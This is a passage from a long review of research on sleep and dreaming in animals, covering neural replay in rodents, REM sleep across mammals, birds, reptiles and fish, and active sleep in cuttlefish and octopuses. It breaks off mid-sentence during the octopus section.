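Recent recordings add evidence that some kind of reactivation happens in REM sleep. Shin, Satchell and colleagues (2026), in *REM sleep prefrontal high-frequency oscillation chains*, recorded from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of ten rats that spent a day alternating between learning a spatial task and sleeping. In NREM sleep, large groups of prefrontal cells that had been active during the task fired again in a single burst. In REM sleep, small groups fired again one after another, in time with the theta rhythm, while activity around them fell.

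Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026), in *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, found replay outside the hippocampus, in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is important for learned skills. They taught mice to poke their noses into five holes in a fixed order and recorded neurons firing in the striatum. A program identified recurring firing sequences without information about what the mice were doing, and many of these sequences corresponded to particular stages of the task. The same sequences recurred in both NREM and REM sleep, but in REM sleep they were rarer and a larger share ran slower than the original movements. Destroying the hippocampus made no detectable difference to how often replay occurred.

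Neither study reproduces Louie and Wilson's result, since the events in the striatum lasted only a few hundred milliseconds. The evidence that a rat's brain replays minutes of running in REM sleep, at close to the original speed, still comes mainly from four rats.

Replay also happens in awake animals. When a rat stops at the end of a track to eat, its place cells often replay the path it has just taken, sometimes in reverse. They can also replay a path from a different enclosure. *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* describes similar events in six Egyptian fruit bats. While the bats rested between flights, their place cells replayed whole flight paths at a much faster speed.

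The contrast between fast replay in ripples and slow replay in REM sleep is also less sharp than it once seemed. The usual methods assume that a replayed path moves at a constant speed, and they discard events that don't fit. Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds*, dropped that assumption in analysing ripples from ten rats, and found that the most common events moved at speeds closer to those of a real rat. But in a ripple lasting a tenth of a second, a replayed position moving at 40 cm per second would cover only about 4 cm. Such an event represents something closer to a single place than a path, whereas the REM patterns Louie and Wilson found covered several laps of the track.

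### The sense of direction in sleeping mice

Attempts to match people's eye movements to their dreams depended on what the sleepers remembered. In *A cognitive process occurring during sleep revealed by rapid eye movements*, Senzai and Scanziani (2022) instead compared the eye movements of sleeping mice with a signal in the brain.

The signal came from head-direction cells, each of which fires most when the animal's head points in a particular direction. In each of six mice, the researchers recorded 30 to 72 of these cells in part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Small cameras on the head filmed both eyes, which was possible during sleep because mice don't always close them.

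While the mice explored an open arena, a program learned to work out their head direction from the cells' activity alone, to within about 10 degrees. About 95% of the mice's quick eye movements went in the same direction as the turn of the head. The researchers then ran the program on 68 minutes of REM sleep. The head was still, but the direction decoded from the cells kept changing, at speeds similar to those of real turns.

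The eye movements matched these virtual turns. When the eyes jumped left after being still for at least 0.4 seconds, the signalled direction usually swung left too, and bigger jumps went with bigger turns. Eye movements that came soon after another tended to go the opposite way, apparently bringing the eyes back towards the centre.

Only 330 of the 6,689 recorded eye movements, about 5%, met the criteria for the first kind. Most therefore did not point where the virtual head was turning, though many were consistent with the eyes recentring. The result is strong evidence that the eyes and the brain's compass work together in REM sleep, as they do in waking.

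Senzai and Scanziani describe the eye movements as "gaze shifts in the virtual world of REM sleep". This suggests that the mouse is looking at something, which the experiment did not test. A common signal, such as one from the brainstem generator that Arnulf proposes, could turn the compass and move the eyes without the mouse seeing anything. The researchers also did not compare the virtual turns with any particular journey, so the result is not evidence of replay in the strict sense.

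### Silent songs

A male zebra finch sings one short song with the same few syllables in the same order, which makes the song easy to look for in sleep. In 2000 Dave and Margoliash reported that neurons in a song-control area of sleeping finches spontaneously fired in bursts like those they produced when the birds sang. Because researchers could record only a few neurons at once, they could not tell which parts of the song the sleeping brain was replaying.

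Young, Mindlin and colleagues (2017), in *Adult zebra finches rehearse highly variable song patterns during sleep*, recorded from the muscles of the syrinx, the bird's vocal organ. Each song syllable requires a characteristic pattern of muscle activity, so a program could search the overnight recordings for those patterns. It found them in all seven birds it searched, over 350 hours of recording. The birds made no sound because they breathed normally, without the strong pulses of air that singing needs.

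Most of the activity only partly matched the song. Of 457 events the researchers classified in detail, more than half were single or partial syllables, and only about 7% were complete songs. Syllables came in the wrong order or lost their first half, and sometimes the muscles on the two sides of the syrinx did not match, which never happened in waking song. Young and colleagues doubt that the birds were replaying the day's singing to strengthen their memory of it. They suggest that the sleeping brain may be trying out variations, or generating errors that help keep the waking song accurate.

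Young and colleagues do not say that the silent songs occur in REM sleep. They describe the earlier neuron recordings only as showing activity at night, and they judged from slow breathing that their own birds were asleep, without recording brain waves. The birdsong findings are therefore evidence about sleep in general and do not link song-like activity to REM sleep in particular.

Mindlin's group later turned this kind of muscle activity into sound. In *Synthesizing avian dreams* (2024), Döppler, Atencio and colleagues generated the song that a sleeping bird's muscles would have produced if it had been singing. They used two great kiskadees, brightly coloured flycatchers, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Translate Sleeping Birds’ Silent Songs Into Sound*. The magazine's headline suggested that they may have recorded a nightmare. One synthetic song included a trill that kiskadees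 use in confrontations, and Mindlin said he imagined the bird reliving a territorial dispute in its dream.

The trill is no more evidence of a dream than the muscle recording was, although hearing it makes a dream easy to imagine. It does make it possible to recognise which call the muscles were forming. The method is also fast enough to run while the bird is asleep, and Mindlin hopes to use it to interact with sleeping birds.

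### Pigeons in a brain scanner

Scanning a sleeping bird shows activity across its whole brain, but not which individual neurons are firing. Ungurean, Behroozi and colleagues (2023), in *Wide-spread brain activation and reduced CSF flow during avian REM sleep*, trained 15 pigeons over 18 days to sleep in an MRI scanner with their heads fixed. A camera filmed their bills and eyes, including the pupils, which are visible through a pigeon's translucent eyelids. The researchers counted a stretch as NREM sleep if the closed eyes, the pupils and the bill were still, and as REM sleep if any of them were moving rapidly.

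Most of the areas that process sight, hearing and touch were more active in REM sleep than in NREM sleep, as were areas that combine the senses and parts of the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. The visual areas included some that process optic flow, the movement of the scene across the eyes as a bird flies. Activity in the hippocampus did not change significantly. This does not rule out replay there, because a few place cells firing in sequence might not alter the scanner's signal.

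These results do not show that pigeons dream of flying. The scene also streams past a walking pigeon, and activity increased very broadly, not just in flight-related areas. The study compared REM with NREM sleep, whereas Siclari's study of people compared dreaming with dreamless sleep, so the extra activity may have nothing to do with dreaming.

Ungurean's earlier recordings show that pigeons' pupils constrict in REM sleep much as they do during courtship, which might mean that the birds are reliving courtship. Ungurean told Knowable Magazine that it is fair to suggest animals dream, but that if we take the reasons one at a time, "none of them is sufficient."

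Pigeons have hundreds of REM episodes a night, but these usually last less than ten seconds. That is too short to replay a sequence as long as those Louie and Wilson found in rats at anything close to waking speed. If pigeons dream in REM sleep, their dreams may be very short, unless they continue from one episode to the next.

### From replay to experience

Louie and Wilson proposed that researchers could use their method to study the content of dreams, which would work only if the rat is dreaming. If it is, we may be able to infer from replay that the dream is about the track, but the same firing could also occur in a rat that experiences nothing. Dennett made essentially the same objection to dream reports.

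Waking replay is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that the brain can replay an experience without the animal reliving it. When a rat pauses to eat and its place cells fire in the reverse of their order along the track, it keeps eating and doesn't behave as though it were running. It might briefly remember the path, but nothing suggests that it feels as if it is back on the track. In people, *Replay of Learned Neural Firing Sequences during Rest in Human Motor Cortex* describes sequences from a practised task recurring both in waking rest and in the lightest stage of NREM sleep. Most of us can rest after practising something without feeling that we are doing it again.

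Someone who thinks replay does produce dreams could reasonably reply that a waking animal is also receiving information from its senses, which may drown out the replay. Sleep greatly reduces that input, so the same activity might become an experience. *To Replay, Perchance to Consolidate* suggests that replay led by the hippocampus may be able to reach the cortex only during sleep. If dreams depend on the cortex, that could explain why an animal would experience replay when asleep but not when awake. But the human recordings, which are from the motor cortex, show replay during waking rest as well, so the difference between sleep and waking cannot be absolute.

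Thompson's findings in mice make it seem less certain that replay involves experience. The mice replayed a skill in the striatum, and the content of the replay predicted how much they improved the next day. People can use a skill such as typing without recalling how they learned it. If the brain strengthens skills by replaying them, much of that replay could happen without any experience, and replay in the hippocampus might strengthen memories of places in the same way.

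Most of the evidence for replay comes from NREM sleep, so replay gives no special reason to connect dreaming with REM sleep. This doesn't count against dreaming, since people also report dreams from NREM sleep. The speed of replay is harder to reconcile with dreaming. Dement and Kleitman's timing tests suggest that dreams unfold over minutes, and a replay lasting a fifth of a second seems too brief for that. The long REM sequences fit much better, but that finding has been replicated less.

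Replay does not always repeat something that happened. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* notes that replayed paths can include places the animal has never visited, and *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* argues that the hippocampus regularly represents alternatives to what the animal did. This makes replay more like dreaming in one respect, since dreams also combine familiar things in new ways. It also makes the content of replay harder to identify, because a researcher can recognise a sequence from the track far more easily than an invented one.

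Unlike other animals, people can say what they dreamed about. *Experimentally inducing dreams of remote emotional memory* (2025) describes studies in which volunteers practised navigating a virtual maze and then slept. Those who remembered dreaming about the maze improved more than those who did not. The researchers defined dreams broadly and counted them from any sleep stage, so the finding does not depend on REM sleep.

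This is the best evidence that dreams are related to the processing that replay is thought to support, but it is a correlation. A motivated volunteer might think about the maze in bed, dream about it and also improve, without the dream or any replay causing the improvement. These studies compared dream reports with performance, so they don't show whether place cells were replaying the maze during the dream.

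Researchers could test whether replay is connected to dreaming in epilepsy patients who have electrodes in their brains for treatment. Jiang, Shamie and colleagues (2017), in *Replay of large-scale spatio-temporal patterns from waking during subsequent NREM sleep*, have already followed patterns of activity in the human cortex from waking into sleep. If researchers also woke such patients repeatedly from sleep after a maze task, they could check whether replay of the maze was more common just before reports of a maze dream than before reports of no experience. If it were equally common before both, replay in a rat would be very weak evidence that the rat was dreaming.

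## REM sleep across mammals, birds, reptiles and fish

Rats, mice and pigeons, which are used in many of the replay and brain-imaging studies, all have REM sleep by the usual standard. Other vertebrates fit that standard less neatly. A sleeping platypus darts its eyes and twitches its bill while its forebrain produces the slow waves of NREM sleep. A bearded dragon's brain activity turns wake-like every minute or two through the night, but its limbs stay still. Any argument that an animal dreams because it has REM sleep therefore depends on which of these signs count as REM sleep.

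### The usual pattern in mammals

Land mammals normally enter REM sleep from NREM sleep and alternate between the two until they wake. The interval between REM periods is 10 to 15 minutes in mice and 70 to 120 minutes in people, according to Yamazaki, Toda and colleagues (2020), *Evolutionary Origin of Distinct NREM and REM Sleep*. Horses, giraffes and elephants spend less than an hour a day in REM sleep, while ferrets and house cats spend three to eight hours. Marsupials alternate between NREM and REM sleep as placental mammals such as cats and people do, so the common ancestor of the two groups probably did too. Their lineages separated roughly 147 to 160 million years ago, according to Mahon (2024), *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

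REM sleep is risky for large animals because their muscles go slack. Many hoofed mammals can stand during NREM sleep but have to lie down for REM sleep, which slows their escape from a predator. A horse that is reluctant to lie down may eventually enter REM sleep while standing, fall and injure itself. In *Developmental and comparative insights into the origins and functions of sleep*, Blumberg, Ungurean and Rattenborg (2025) infer that REM sleep does something important that requires reduced muscle tone, because otherwise hoofed mammals should have lost it or evolved a version that works standing up.

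Some mammals have very little REM sleep, or have it irregularly. Researchers recorded the trunk movements of two wild African elephants and found that they slept about two hours a day, mostly standing, and lay down only every third or fourth day. Manger and Siegel suggest that elephants may have REM sleep only on those days, though nobody recorded the animals' brain activity. The Arabian oryx cuts its REM sleep to a few minutes a day in summer, possibly to keep its brain from overheating.

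### Platypuses and echidnas

The egg-laying mammals, or monotremes, split from all other mammals about 166 to 186 million years ago. In 1999 Siegel and colleagues reported that the platypus, a monotreme, spends up to eight hours a day asleep with slack muscles, rapid eye movements and twitches of the head and bill. During most of this time, however, its EEG shows moderate or large waves, much as in NREM sleep. The platypus therefore has as much REM sleep as almost any mammal if researchers score it by its body, but very little if they score it by its EEG.

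The evidence on echidnas is contradictory. Two early studies found only still sleep with slow waves. In the second, published in 1996, Siegel's group also recorded from brainstem neurons, which fired in the irregular way typical of REM sleep in other mammals. This suggested that early mammals had a single kind of sleep, which combined REM-like activity in the brainstem with slow waves in the cortex, and that REM and non-REM sleep separated later. In 2000 Nicol and colleagues recorded echidnas at other temperatures and found rapid eye movements with an activated EEG. They proposed that unnatural temperatures had suppressed REM sleep in the earlier studies.

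Their explanation is plausible, because cold suppresses REM sleep in other mammals. *A Study on REM Sleep Homeostasis in the Day-Active Tree Shrew*, for example, reports that REM sleep fell sharply at low temperatures while NREM sleep was unaffected. But the platypus's slow waves still need explaining, and the dispute over echidnas remains open.

Even researchers who accept the same recordings of monotreme sleep describe them differently. Manger and Siegel say that monotremes have NREM sleep and an abundant but unusual form of REM sleep. Lesku, Meyer and colleagues (2011), in *Ostriches Sleep like Platypuses*, say that they have a single state that combines the two.

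### Sleeping at sea

Cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) sleep with one half of the brain at a time. One hemisphere produces slow waves while the other looks awake, and the eye connected to the sleeping half closes. Small species often keep swimming. An early study reported an episode of REM sleep in a pilot whale, with an activated EEG and slack trunk muscles, but no later EEG study of a cetacean has found clear signs of it.

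Whales and dolphins observed without electrodes have shown a few hints of REM sleep. They occasionally twitch while resting with closed eyes, and one gray whale tilted to one side as it twitched. Sperm whales sometimes hang vertically in the water, unresponsive, in a posture that their buoyant heads would produce without muscular effort. Blumberg and colleagues also point out in their 2020 review that REM sleep may fail to appear under unnatural recording conditions, as it does in some other animals. The recordings are good evidence that cetaceans have little REM sleep, but weaker evidence that they have none.

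Fur seals allow a better test because the same animal sleeps differently on land and in water. On land, a fur seal sleeps with both halves of its brain at once and has about as much REM sleep as a person. In water, it floats on its side, paddles with one flipper to keep its nostrils above the surface, and mostly sleeps with one half of its brain at a time. When it enters REM sleep, it stops paddling and its head sinks.

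In 2018 Lyamin and colleagues reported that northern fur seals' REM sleep fell to very low levels when they had to sleep in seawater for two weeks. *Eye state asymmetry during aquatic unihemispheric slow wave sleep* describes the four young seals used, each kept in its own indoor pool. According to *The missing cost of ecological sleep loss*, their REM sleep did not rebound when they returned to land. Zimmer (2018) slightly overstated the result in the New York Times by writing that swimming fur seals switch off REM sleep "entirely". Wild fur seals can spend seven months at sea, so they may go most of the year with almost no REM sleep.

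Fur seals didn't make up for lost REM sleep, and neither did tree shrews that lost it in the cold. Yamazaki and colleagues suggest that REM sleep may reverse changes that occur when the whole brain is in NREM sleep, such as cooling. A seal that keeps half its brain awake might not need this. But mammals can have REM sleep in water. True seals, such as elephant seals, hold their breath through it, and manatees have about 15 minutes of it a day.

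### Do all mammals dream?

Manger and Siegel considered what these differences imply for dreaming under a "hard stance", which counts only experiences in REM sleep as dreams, and a "soft stance", which also counts experiences in NREM sleep. Most of their conclusions depend on which stance one takes.

| Animal | What researchers have observed | If only REM experience counts | If NREM experience also counts |
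|---|---|---|---|
| Whales and dolphins | One-sided slow waves; no clear REM sleep | No dreams | Possible, but probably faint |
| Fur seals at sea | Mostly one-sided slow waves; almost no REM sleep | No dreams until they return to land | Possible, perhaps as in dolphins |
| Platypus and echidna | REM signs in the brainstem and body; slow waves in the forebrain | Unlikely | Possible |
| African elephant | Lying down every third or fourth day; no EEG | Possible on those days | Possible on most days |
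| Rock hyrax (a small relative of elephants) | REM sleep, NREM sleep and a third state with features of both | Possible | Possible, perhaps of three kinds |

The conclusion that cetaceans and fur seals do not dream rests on the absence of REM sleep, which is well documented in fur seals and less certain in cetaceans. For monotremes, the same conclusion rests on an apparent disconnection between the brainstem and the forebrain. The brainstem behaves as it does in REM sleep, but the forebrain, which would have to produce the dream, does not.

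The strict view that dreaming requires REM sleep is hard to defend, because people report so many dreams from NREM sleep. If that view is wrong about people, it is a poor reason to conclude that dolphins don't dream.

The soft stance avoids this problem but does not show that all mammals dream. Manger and Siegel conclude in one place that on this view "all mammals dream", because all mammals have some form of NREM sleep, but elsewhere they say only that all mammals have the potential to. The evidence supports only the weaker claim, since even people often report no experience from NREM sleep. Both stances also assume that the cortex of other mammals can generate dreams. Manger and Siegel acknowledge that if only the human cortex can, no other animal dreams.

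They think cetaceans are the mammals least likely to dream, even on the soft stance. Cetaceans have a small corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, so a sleeping hemisphere would get little help from the other in constructing a dream. Their hippocampus is also small, which might leave fewer memories to draw on. A dolphin that dreamed with one hemisphere while watching the sea with the other would also have to cope with a real world and an imaginary one at once.

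The last point is the weakest. People usually lie still during NREM dreams even though their muscles are not blocked as they are in REM sleep, so a dream need not interfere with what the body is doing. The points about anatomy are reasons to expect simpler dreams, not an absence of dreams, since a single image in one hemisphere would still be a dream-like experience.

If the posterior "hot zone" findings in people are right, the location of the platypus's slow waves matters more than the name of its sleep stage. A platypus might be more likely to dream if slow waves were absent from the equivalent area than if they filled its whole cortex.

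### Short bouts in birds

Birds show most of the signs of mammalian REM sleep. Their brain activity becomes wake-like, their eyes move under closed lids, they twitch, and they stop regulating their temperature. But their REM episodes are usually brief, like the pigeon's, and their muscles relax only partly. Blumberg and colleagues report that the journal *Science* rejected the first paper to describe REM sleep in birds, partly for these reasons, and the paper appeared in *Poultry Science* instead.

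Even large birds that sleep on the ground have brief REM episodes, so the need to avoid falling off a branch doesn't seem to explain why the episodes are short. Birds also don't need to lie down for REM sleep. A goose can balance on one leg throughout, and great frigatebirds, which are large seabirds, have REM sleep in flight. The muscles that relax are mainly in the neck. When a goose rests its head on its back, its neck muscles go slack, as a mammal's would, but when its head is unsupported, they keep some tone and the head droops slowly.

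Many short episodes can add up to a lot of REM sleep. Budgerigars spend over 30% of their night's sleep in it, according to *Budgerigars have complex sleep structure similar to that of mammals*, compared with 20–25% in people. An earlier study of the same species found about 5%, and older studies of other birds probably underestimated it as well. The budgerigars also alternated between periods of mostly NREM sleep and periods of frequent REM bouts, in a rhythm of about half an hour. Pigeons have more REM sleep after sleep deprivation, a rebound that fur seals lack.

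Nobody has found the hippocampal theta rhythm of mammalian REM sleep in a sleeping bird. Most researchers take this as a sign that REM sleep does not require theta. If Pagel is right that theta defines REM sleep, however, birds do not have REM sleep.

Ostriches mix features of REM and NREM sleep, which is unusual among birds. Lesku and colleagues found that an ostrich's eyes move rapidly and its head droops while its forebrain switches between wake-like activity and slow waves. This mixture seems to be peculiar to ostriches rather than inherited from early birds. The elegant crested tinamou, a small flying bird from the same early branch of the bird family tree, has ordinary, well-separated NREM and REM sleep, and it is probably more like the ancestors of the group. Platypuses also have mixed sleep and belong to an early branch of mammals, so the ostrich's sleep could have been evidence that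 both groups preserved an older kind. *Local Aspects of Avian Non-REM and REM Sleep* suggests that the tinamou's sleep therefore also weakens the case for treating monotreme sleep as the original mammalian kind.

### Two lizards that disagree

Until 2016, most researchers thought that only mammals and birds had two distinct sleep stages. Earlier claims of REM sleep in reptiles were hard to assess because EEG recordings from a reptile's simple cortex do not distinguish sleep from waking well, and a lizard that moved its eyes might have briefly woken up. In 2016, Shein-Idelson and colleagues recorded from sleeping Australian bearded dragons with electrodes in the dorsal ventricular ridge, a large forebrain region whose counterpart in mammals is uncertain.

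Brain recordings from sleeping bearded dragons alternated between two patterns. In one, large, sharp waves appeared once or twice a second, somewhat like the slow waves of NREM sleep. In the other, fast activity resembled waking, and the eyes sometimes moved beneath closed lids. Each pattern filled about half of a roughly 80-second cycle. A dragon has 200 to 250 such cycles a night, according to Bernstein Network (2024), whereas a person has about five. Gilles Laurent, the senior researcher, told Science News Explores, in *Dragons sleep like mammals and birds*, that two-stage sleep probably came from a common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals that lived 300 to 320 million years ago.

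Two years later Libourel, Barrillot and colleagues, in *Partial homologies between sleep states in lizards, mammals, and birds*, repeated the finding in bearded dragons but found a different pattern in another lizard, the Argentine tegu. During the tegu's REM-like state, its forebrain produced a steady 15 Hz rhythm that did not appear during waking. The state took up only about a seventh of the tegu's sleep and came at irregular intervals, mostly near the beginning or end of the night. Fluoxetine, an antidepressant that suppresses REM sleep in mammals, also suppressed the 15 Hz rhythm, which is some evidence of a shared mechanism. Neither lizard showed clear twitching or a loss of muscle tone tied to the REM-like state. Muscle tone is not a very useful sign of REM sleep in reptiles, though, because it seems to be low whenever they rest.

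Bearded dragons have wake-like brain activity during sleep, as mammals do in REM sleep, but tegus do not. The same laboratory recorded both lizards with the same methods, so the species probably do differ.

### A slow rhythm inside NREM sleep

The regularity of the dragon's cycle suggests that its two "stages" could instead be the two halves of an infraslow rhythm, like the one in mammalian NREM sleep. In mammals, brain activity, heart rate and pupil size rise and fall together about every 50 seconds during NREM sleep. This rhythm follows the release of noradrenaline, a chemical that promotes alertness, and the sleeper is easier to wake in one half than in the other.

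Bergel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-dependent infraslow rhythms are evolutionarily conserved across reptiles and mammals*, measured how the strength of brain activity between 10 and 30 Hz changed during sleep in seven lizard species, people, rats and pigeons. It rose and fell in every species, with a typical period of 84 to 135 seconds in the lizards and about 50 seconds in the others during NREM sleep. They attribute the difference to temperature, since the lizards were at 20–27°C and the other animals were much warmer.

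Across the ten species, the period of the rhythm was closely related to body temperature. This is limited evidence that temperature affects the rhythm, because the species fall into a cool group and a warm one, and any difference in period between the two groups would have produced a similar correlation. Individual lizards provide better evidence, since their cycles speed up when they are warmed.

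The researchers also used ultrasound to track blood volume in the brains of four bearded dragons and four mice. In the dragons, it rose and fell throughout the brain about every 100 seconds, in step with the electrical rhythm. The mice had a similar rhythm every 50 seconds, which was more closely tied to brain activity in NREM sleep than in REM sleep. Male panther chameleons brightened and darkened as they slept, and they tended to open their eyes in the phase that would correspond to REM sleep. If these openings were brief arousals, the chameleons' eye movements may have been glances at their surroundings.

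Bergel and colleagues conclude that their findings are inconsistent with the claim that the lizards' fast phase shows REM sleep in a common ancestor. The findings make it much less likely that the dragon's fast phase is REM sleep, but do not rule it out. As they mention, other researchers have reported infraslow changes within mammalian REM sleep too, so a slow rhythm alone does not identify a sleep stage. The blood-volume comparison is more specific, but it involved only one lizard species.

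*Central pattern generator control of a vertebrate ultradian sleep rhythm* (2024) attributes the bearded dragon's sleep cycle to a pattern generator, the kind of circuit that produces the rhythms of walking and breathing. Flashes of light at night could shift the cycle forwards or backwards. The paper suggests that mammals inherited a similar rhythm and now use it to set when they can enter REM sleep. In that case, the lizard would have a precursor of the mechanism that times REM sleep, but not REM sleep itself.

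A newer paper, *Non-invasive wireless electroencephalographic recording of the sleep–wake cycle*, reports a REM-like state in the Aldabra giant tortoise, identified by fast, low-amplitude brain activity while the animal was not moving about. A tortoise that was awake but resting might fit this description, so this is weak evidence until researchers test how hard the animal is to rouse in that state.

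### Zebrafish

In 2019 Leung and colleagues extended the search to fish. They held larval zebrafish still in a gel and used a microscope to follow activity through the whole brain and body. They could do this because the larvae are transparent and carried a fluorescent marker that lights up when cells are active.

"Neural signatures of sleep in zebrafish" (2019) described two sleep states. In "slow bursting sleep", cells in the upper forebrain fired together in bursts separated by silence, somewhat as in mammalian NREM sleep. "Propagating wave sleep" began with a contraction of the trunk muscles lasting 10–15 seconds. A wave of activity then travelled from the base of the brain to the forebrain and could last several minutes. The fish's heartbeat became irregular, as it does in mammalian REM sleep. Melanin-concentrating hormone, which helps to produce REM sleep in mice, also regulated this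 state in the fish. The researchers suggested that both kinds of sleep evolved more than 450 million years ago.

The differences from REM sleep are as striking as the similarities. The fish had a single long muscle contraction rather than twitches, and their eyes did not move, although they could. Afterwards their brain activity stayed below its waking level for 20 minutes or more, which never happens after REM sleep in mammals or birds.

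In 2023 Choudhary and colleagues imaged young zebrafish that could swim freely, and found a different REM-like state. It occurred by day, straight after waking. The fish tilted, their eyes flicked regularly from side to side, and their brains were less active than during waking. Holding the fish in gel may have produced or hidden some of these features, and until somebody explains the discrepancy, neither state is good evidence of REM sleep in fish. *Zebrafish sleep displays distinct sub-states* divides zebrafish sleep in another way, into light and deep sleep.

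The table compares the signs of REM sleep, or of the state that researchers have proposed as its equivalent, in nine kinds of vertebrate.

| Animal | Forebrain activity | Eyes | Muscles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Wake-like | Rapid movements | Slack, with twitches |
| Platypus | Mostly slow waves | Rapid movements | Slack, with twitches of the head and bill |
| Whales and dolphins | Wake-like in one report only | No clear rapid movements | Occasional twitches; possible loss of tone |
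| Pigeon | Wake-like | Rapid movements | Neck relaxes; legs keep their tone |
| Owl | Wake-like | Almost fixed in the skull | Head drops; twitches |
| Ostrich | Switches between wake-like and slow waves | Rapid movements | Head droops; neck often slack |
| Bearded dragon | Wake-like | Some movements | No clear change or twitching |
| Argentine tegu | 15 Hz rhythm not found in waking | Some movements | Rare twitches, not clearly linked to the state |
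| Zebrafish larva, held still | Wave of activity from the base of the brain | No movements | One long contraction of the trunk |
| Zebrafish larva, swimming freely | Less active than in waking | Regular side-to-side movements | Body tilts |

### Common origin or convergence

Mammals and birds last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago. Either that ancestor already had REM sleep, or the two groups evolved it separately. Sleep leaves no fossils, so researchers have to infer the answer from living animals.

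One method is to place REM sleep on the family tree and look for the history that needs the fewest changes. Crocodiles are the closest living relatives of birds, followed by turtles and then lizards. If only mammals and birds have REM sleep, inheriting it from their common ancestor would require four changes, one gain followed by separate losses in lizards, turtles and crocodiles. Evolving it separately would require only two, so convergence would be the simpler explanation.

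If the bearded dragon's REM-like state is genuine REM sleep, a common origin requires one gain and two losses, and separate origins require three gains, so the two explanations tie. If the giant tortoise has REM sleep too, a common origin needs only two changes and separate origins need four. A few disputed recordings can therefore reverse the answer. Counting changes this way also assumes that gaining and losing a trait are equally likely, although a complex trait is probably easier to lose than to evolve. Older studies found no REM-like sleep in crocodiles and turtles, but they may have missed it.

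Researchers also look for sleep mechanisms that species share. The hormone that regulates propagating wave sleep in zebrafish and the effect of fluoxetine on the tegu suggest such mechanisms but do not prove them, because vertebrates have many brain chemicals in common, and the same chemical can serve different purposes in different species. The evidence would be stronger if the same groups of brainstem cells produced the same combination of signs in each species.

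Mammals and birds both generate their own body heat and largely stop regulating their temperature in REM sleep, so some researchers proposed that REM sleep evolved along with warm-bloodedness, separately in each group. Finding REM sleep in a cold-blooded lizard would refute this. But whether a lizard can count as evidence depends on how researchers define REM sleep beforehand. If the definition requires a pause in heat production, no lizard can meet it, whatever its brain does. Blumberg and colleagues used the bearded dragon to illustrate this problem in 2020.

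### REM sleep as a bundle of traits

For this reason, Blumberg and colleagues recommend that researchers stop asking which animals have REM sleep and instead trace the evolutionary history of each component. The components may work together, or they may do unrelated jobs despite occurring in the same sleep state.

The components of REM sleep do not always occur together. Owls have no rapid eye movements because their large, tubular eyes barely move in the skull. Moles, whose visual system has shrunk, have none either. Male armadillos have erections in NREM sleep, whereas men and male rats have them in REM sleep. In laboratory mice, some layers of the sensory cortex produce slow waves during REM sleep while the surface EEG looks activated. In rats, the hippocampus often enters REM sleep before the cortex does.

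Some components of REM sleep seem harder to separate from it than others. Muscle tone falls to some degree during REM sleep throughout mammals and birds, even when this causes horses to fall and fur seals to sink, so Blumberg, Ungurean and Rattenborg treat reduced tone as a necessary part of the state. But if researchers also require wake-like forebrain activity, the platypus mostly doesn't meet the definition.

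This approach also changes how useful a REM-like state is as evidence of dreaming. In people, dreaming seems to depend on the state of the forebrain, so an owl's motionless eyes are no reason to think it dreams less than a pigeon, and a platypus's twitching bill is little reason to think it dreams. The bearded dragon's wake-like forebrain activity is more relevant, but it may come from brief arousals during something like NREM sleep.

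Closely related animals do not always have similar sleep. Blumberg, Ungurean and Rattenborg think the active sleep of octopuses and cuttlefish is more like mammalian REM sleep than anything yet found in lizards or fish. In octopuses, it combines bouts of movement with wake-like brain activity.

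## Active sleep in octopuses and cuttlefish

Octopuses and cuttlefish are cephalopods, a group of large-brained molluscs, and their skin makes their sleep unusually easy to study. The skin contains thousands of chromatophores, tiny sacs of pigment with muscles attached. Signals from the brain make these muscles contract, which stretches the sacs and darkens the skin until the muscles relax and it turns pale again. When a sleeping cephalopod changes colour, observers can therefore see the effect of signals leaving its brain.

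### Cuttlefish that change colour as they rest

The earliest reports of active sleep in cuttlefish were brief conference abstracts. Frank, Waldrop and colleagues (2012) published a fuller account in *A Preliminary Analysis of Sleep-Like States in the Cuttlefish Sepia officinalis*. They filmed five common cuttlefish, all near the end of their lives, for 48 hours each. The animals rested on gravel or buried themselves in it. Three of them each had a single bout of activity after a still period. During these bouts, which lasted a little over two minutes, their eyes seemed to move beneath closed lids, their arm tips curled and twitched, and patterns came and went on their skin.

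Some skin markings, such as a white square on the back and a white bar on the head, tended to appear together, as they had in an earlier analysis of the species' patterns.

The researchers also tested for sleep rebound in four younger cuttlefish. They kept the animals swimming for two days by surrounding them with moving shapes, and the cuttlefish rested more than usual over the next 24 hours. But none of them had a bout of active sleep, before or afterwards, so the rebound is evidence only about quiet rest. Because the bouts occurred only in old animals, they could have been a symptom of ageing.

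Iglesias, Boal and colleagues largely removed that doubt in *Cyclic nature of the REM sleep-like state in the cuttlefish Sepia officinalis* (2019), which reports 55 bouts of active sleep in six healthy adults over 919 hours of video. The bouts lasted 2.4 minutes on average and began about every 36 minutes during sleep periods of around three hours. Two of the animals had no bouts during unbroken recordings of 53 and 40 hours. Stress could explain this, or cuttlefish may not need active sleep every day.

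Three of the cuttlefish changed pattern 39 to 57 times a minute during active sleep, compared with less than once a minute when awake. One of the researchers, who had studied the species' markings for many years, judged by eye that over 90% of the patterns differed from those of awake animals behaving normally. Some cuttlefish darkened the bar on only one side of the head, for example, or showed a white square that made them stand out against the gravel. Iglesias and colleagues interpret these patterns as fragments of waking patterns in new combinations. They compare this with the way human REM sleep mixes old and recent memories, but call the comparison speculative.

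Neither group measured the arousal threshold, so the cuttlefish might have been awake during the bouts, though both groups thought this unlikely. The animals were alone, with no predator or rival to signal to, and Frank's group noted that the patterns did not match the species' known hunting, mating or defensive displays.

### The first detailed study of octopuses

Medeiros, Paiva and colleagues (2021), in *Cyclic alternation of quiet and active sleep states in the octopus*, tested arousal in another cephalopod, *Octopus insularis*. They filmed four octopuses by day for about 181 hours. In quiet sleep, which typically lasted about seven minutes at a time, the animals were pale and their pupils narrowed to slits. Active sleep usually followed quiet sleep and typically lasted 41 seconds. Most bouts of active sleep came 26 to 39 minutes after the previous one, and they took up only about 0.5%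 of the recordings.

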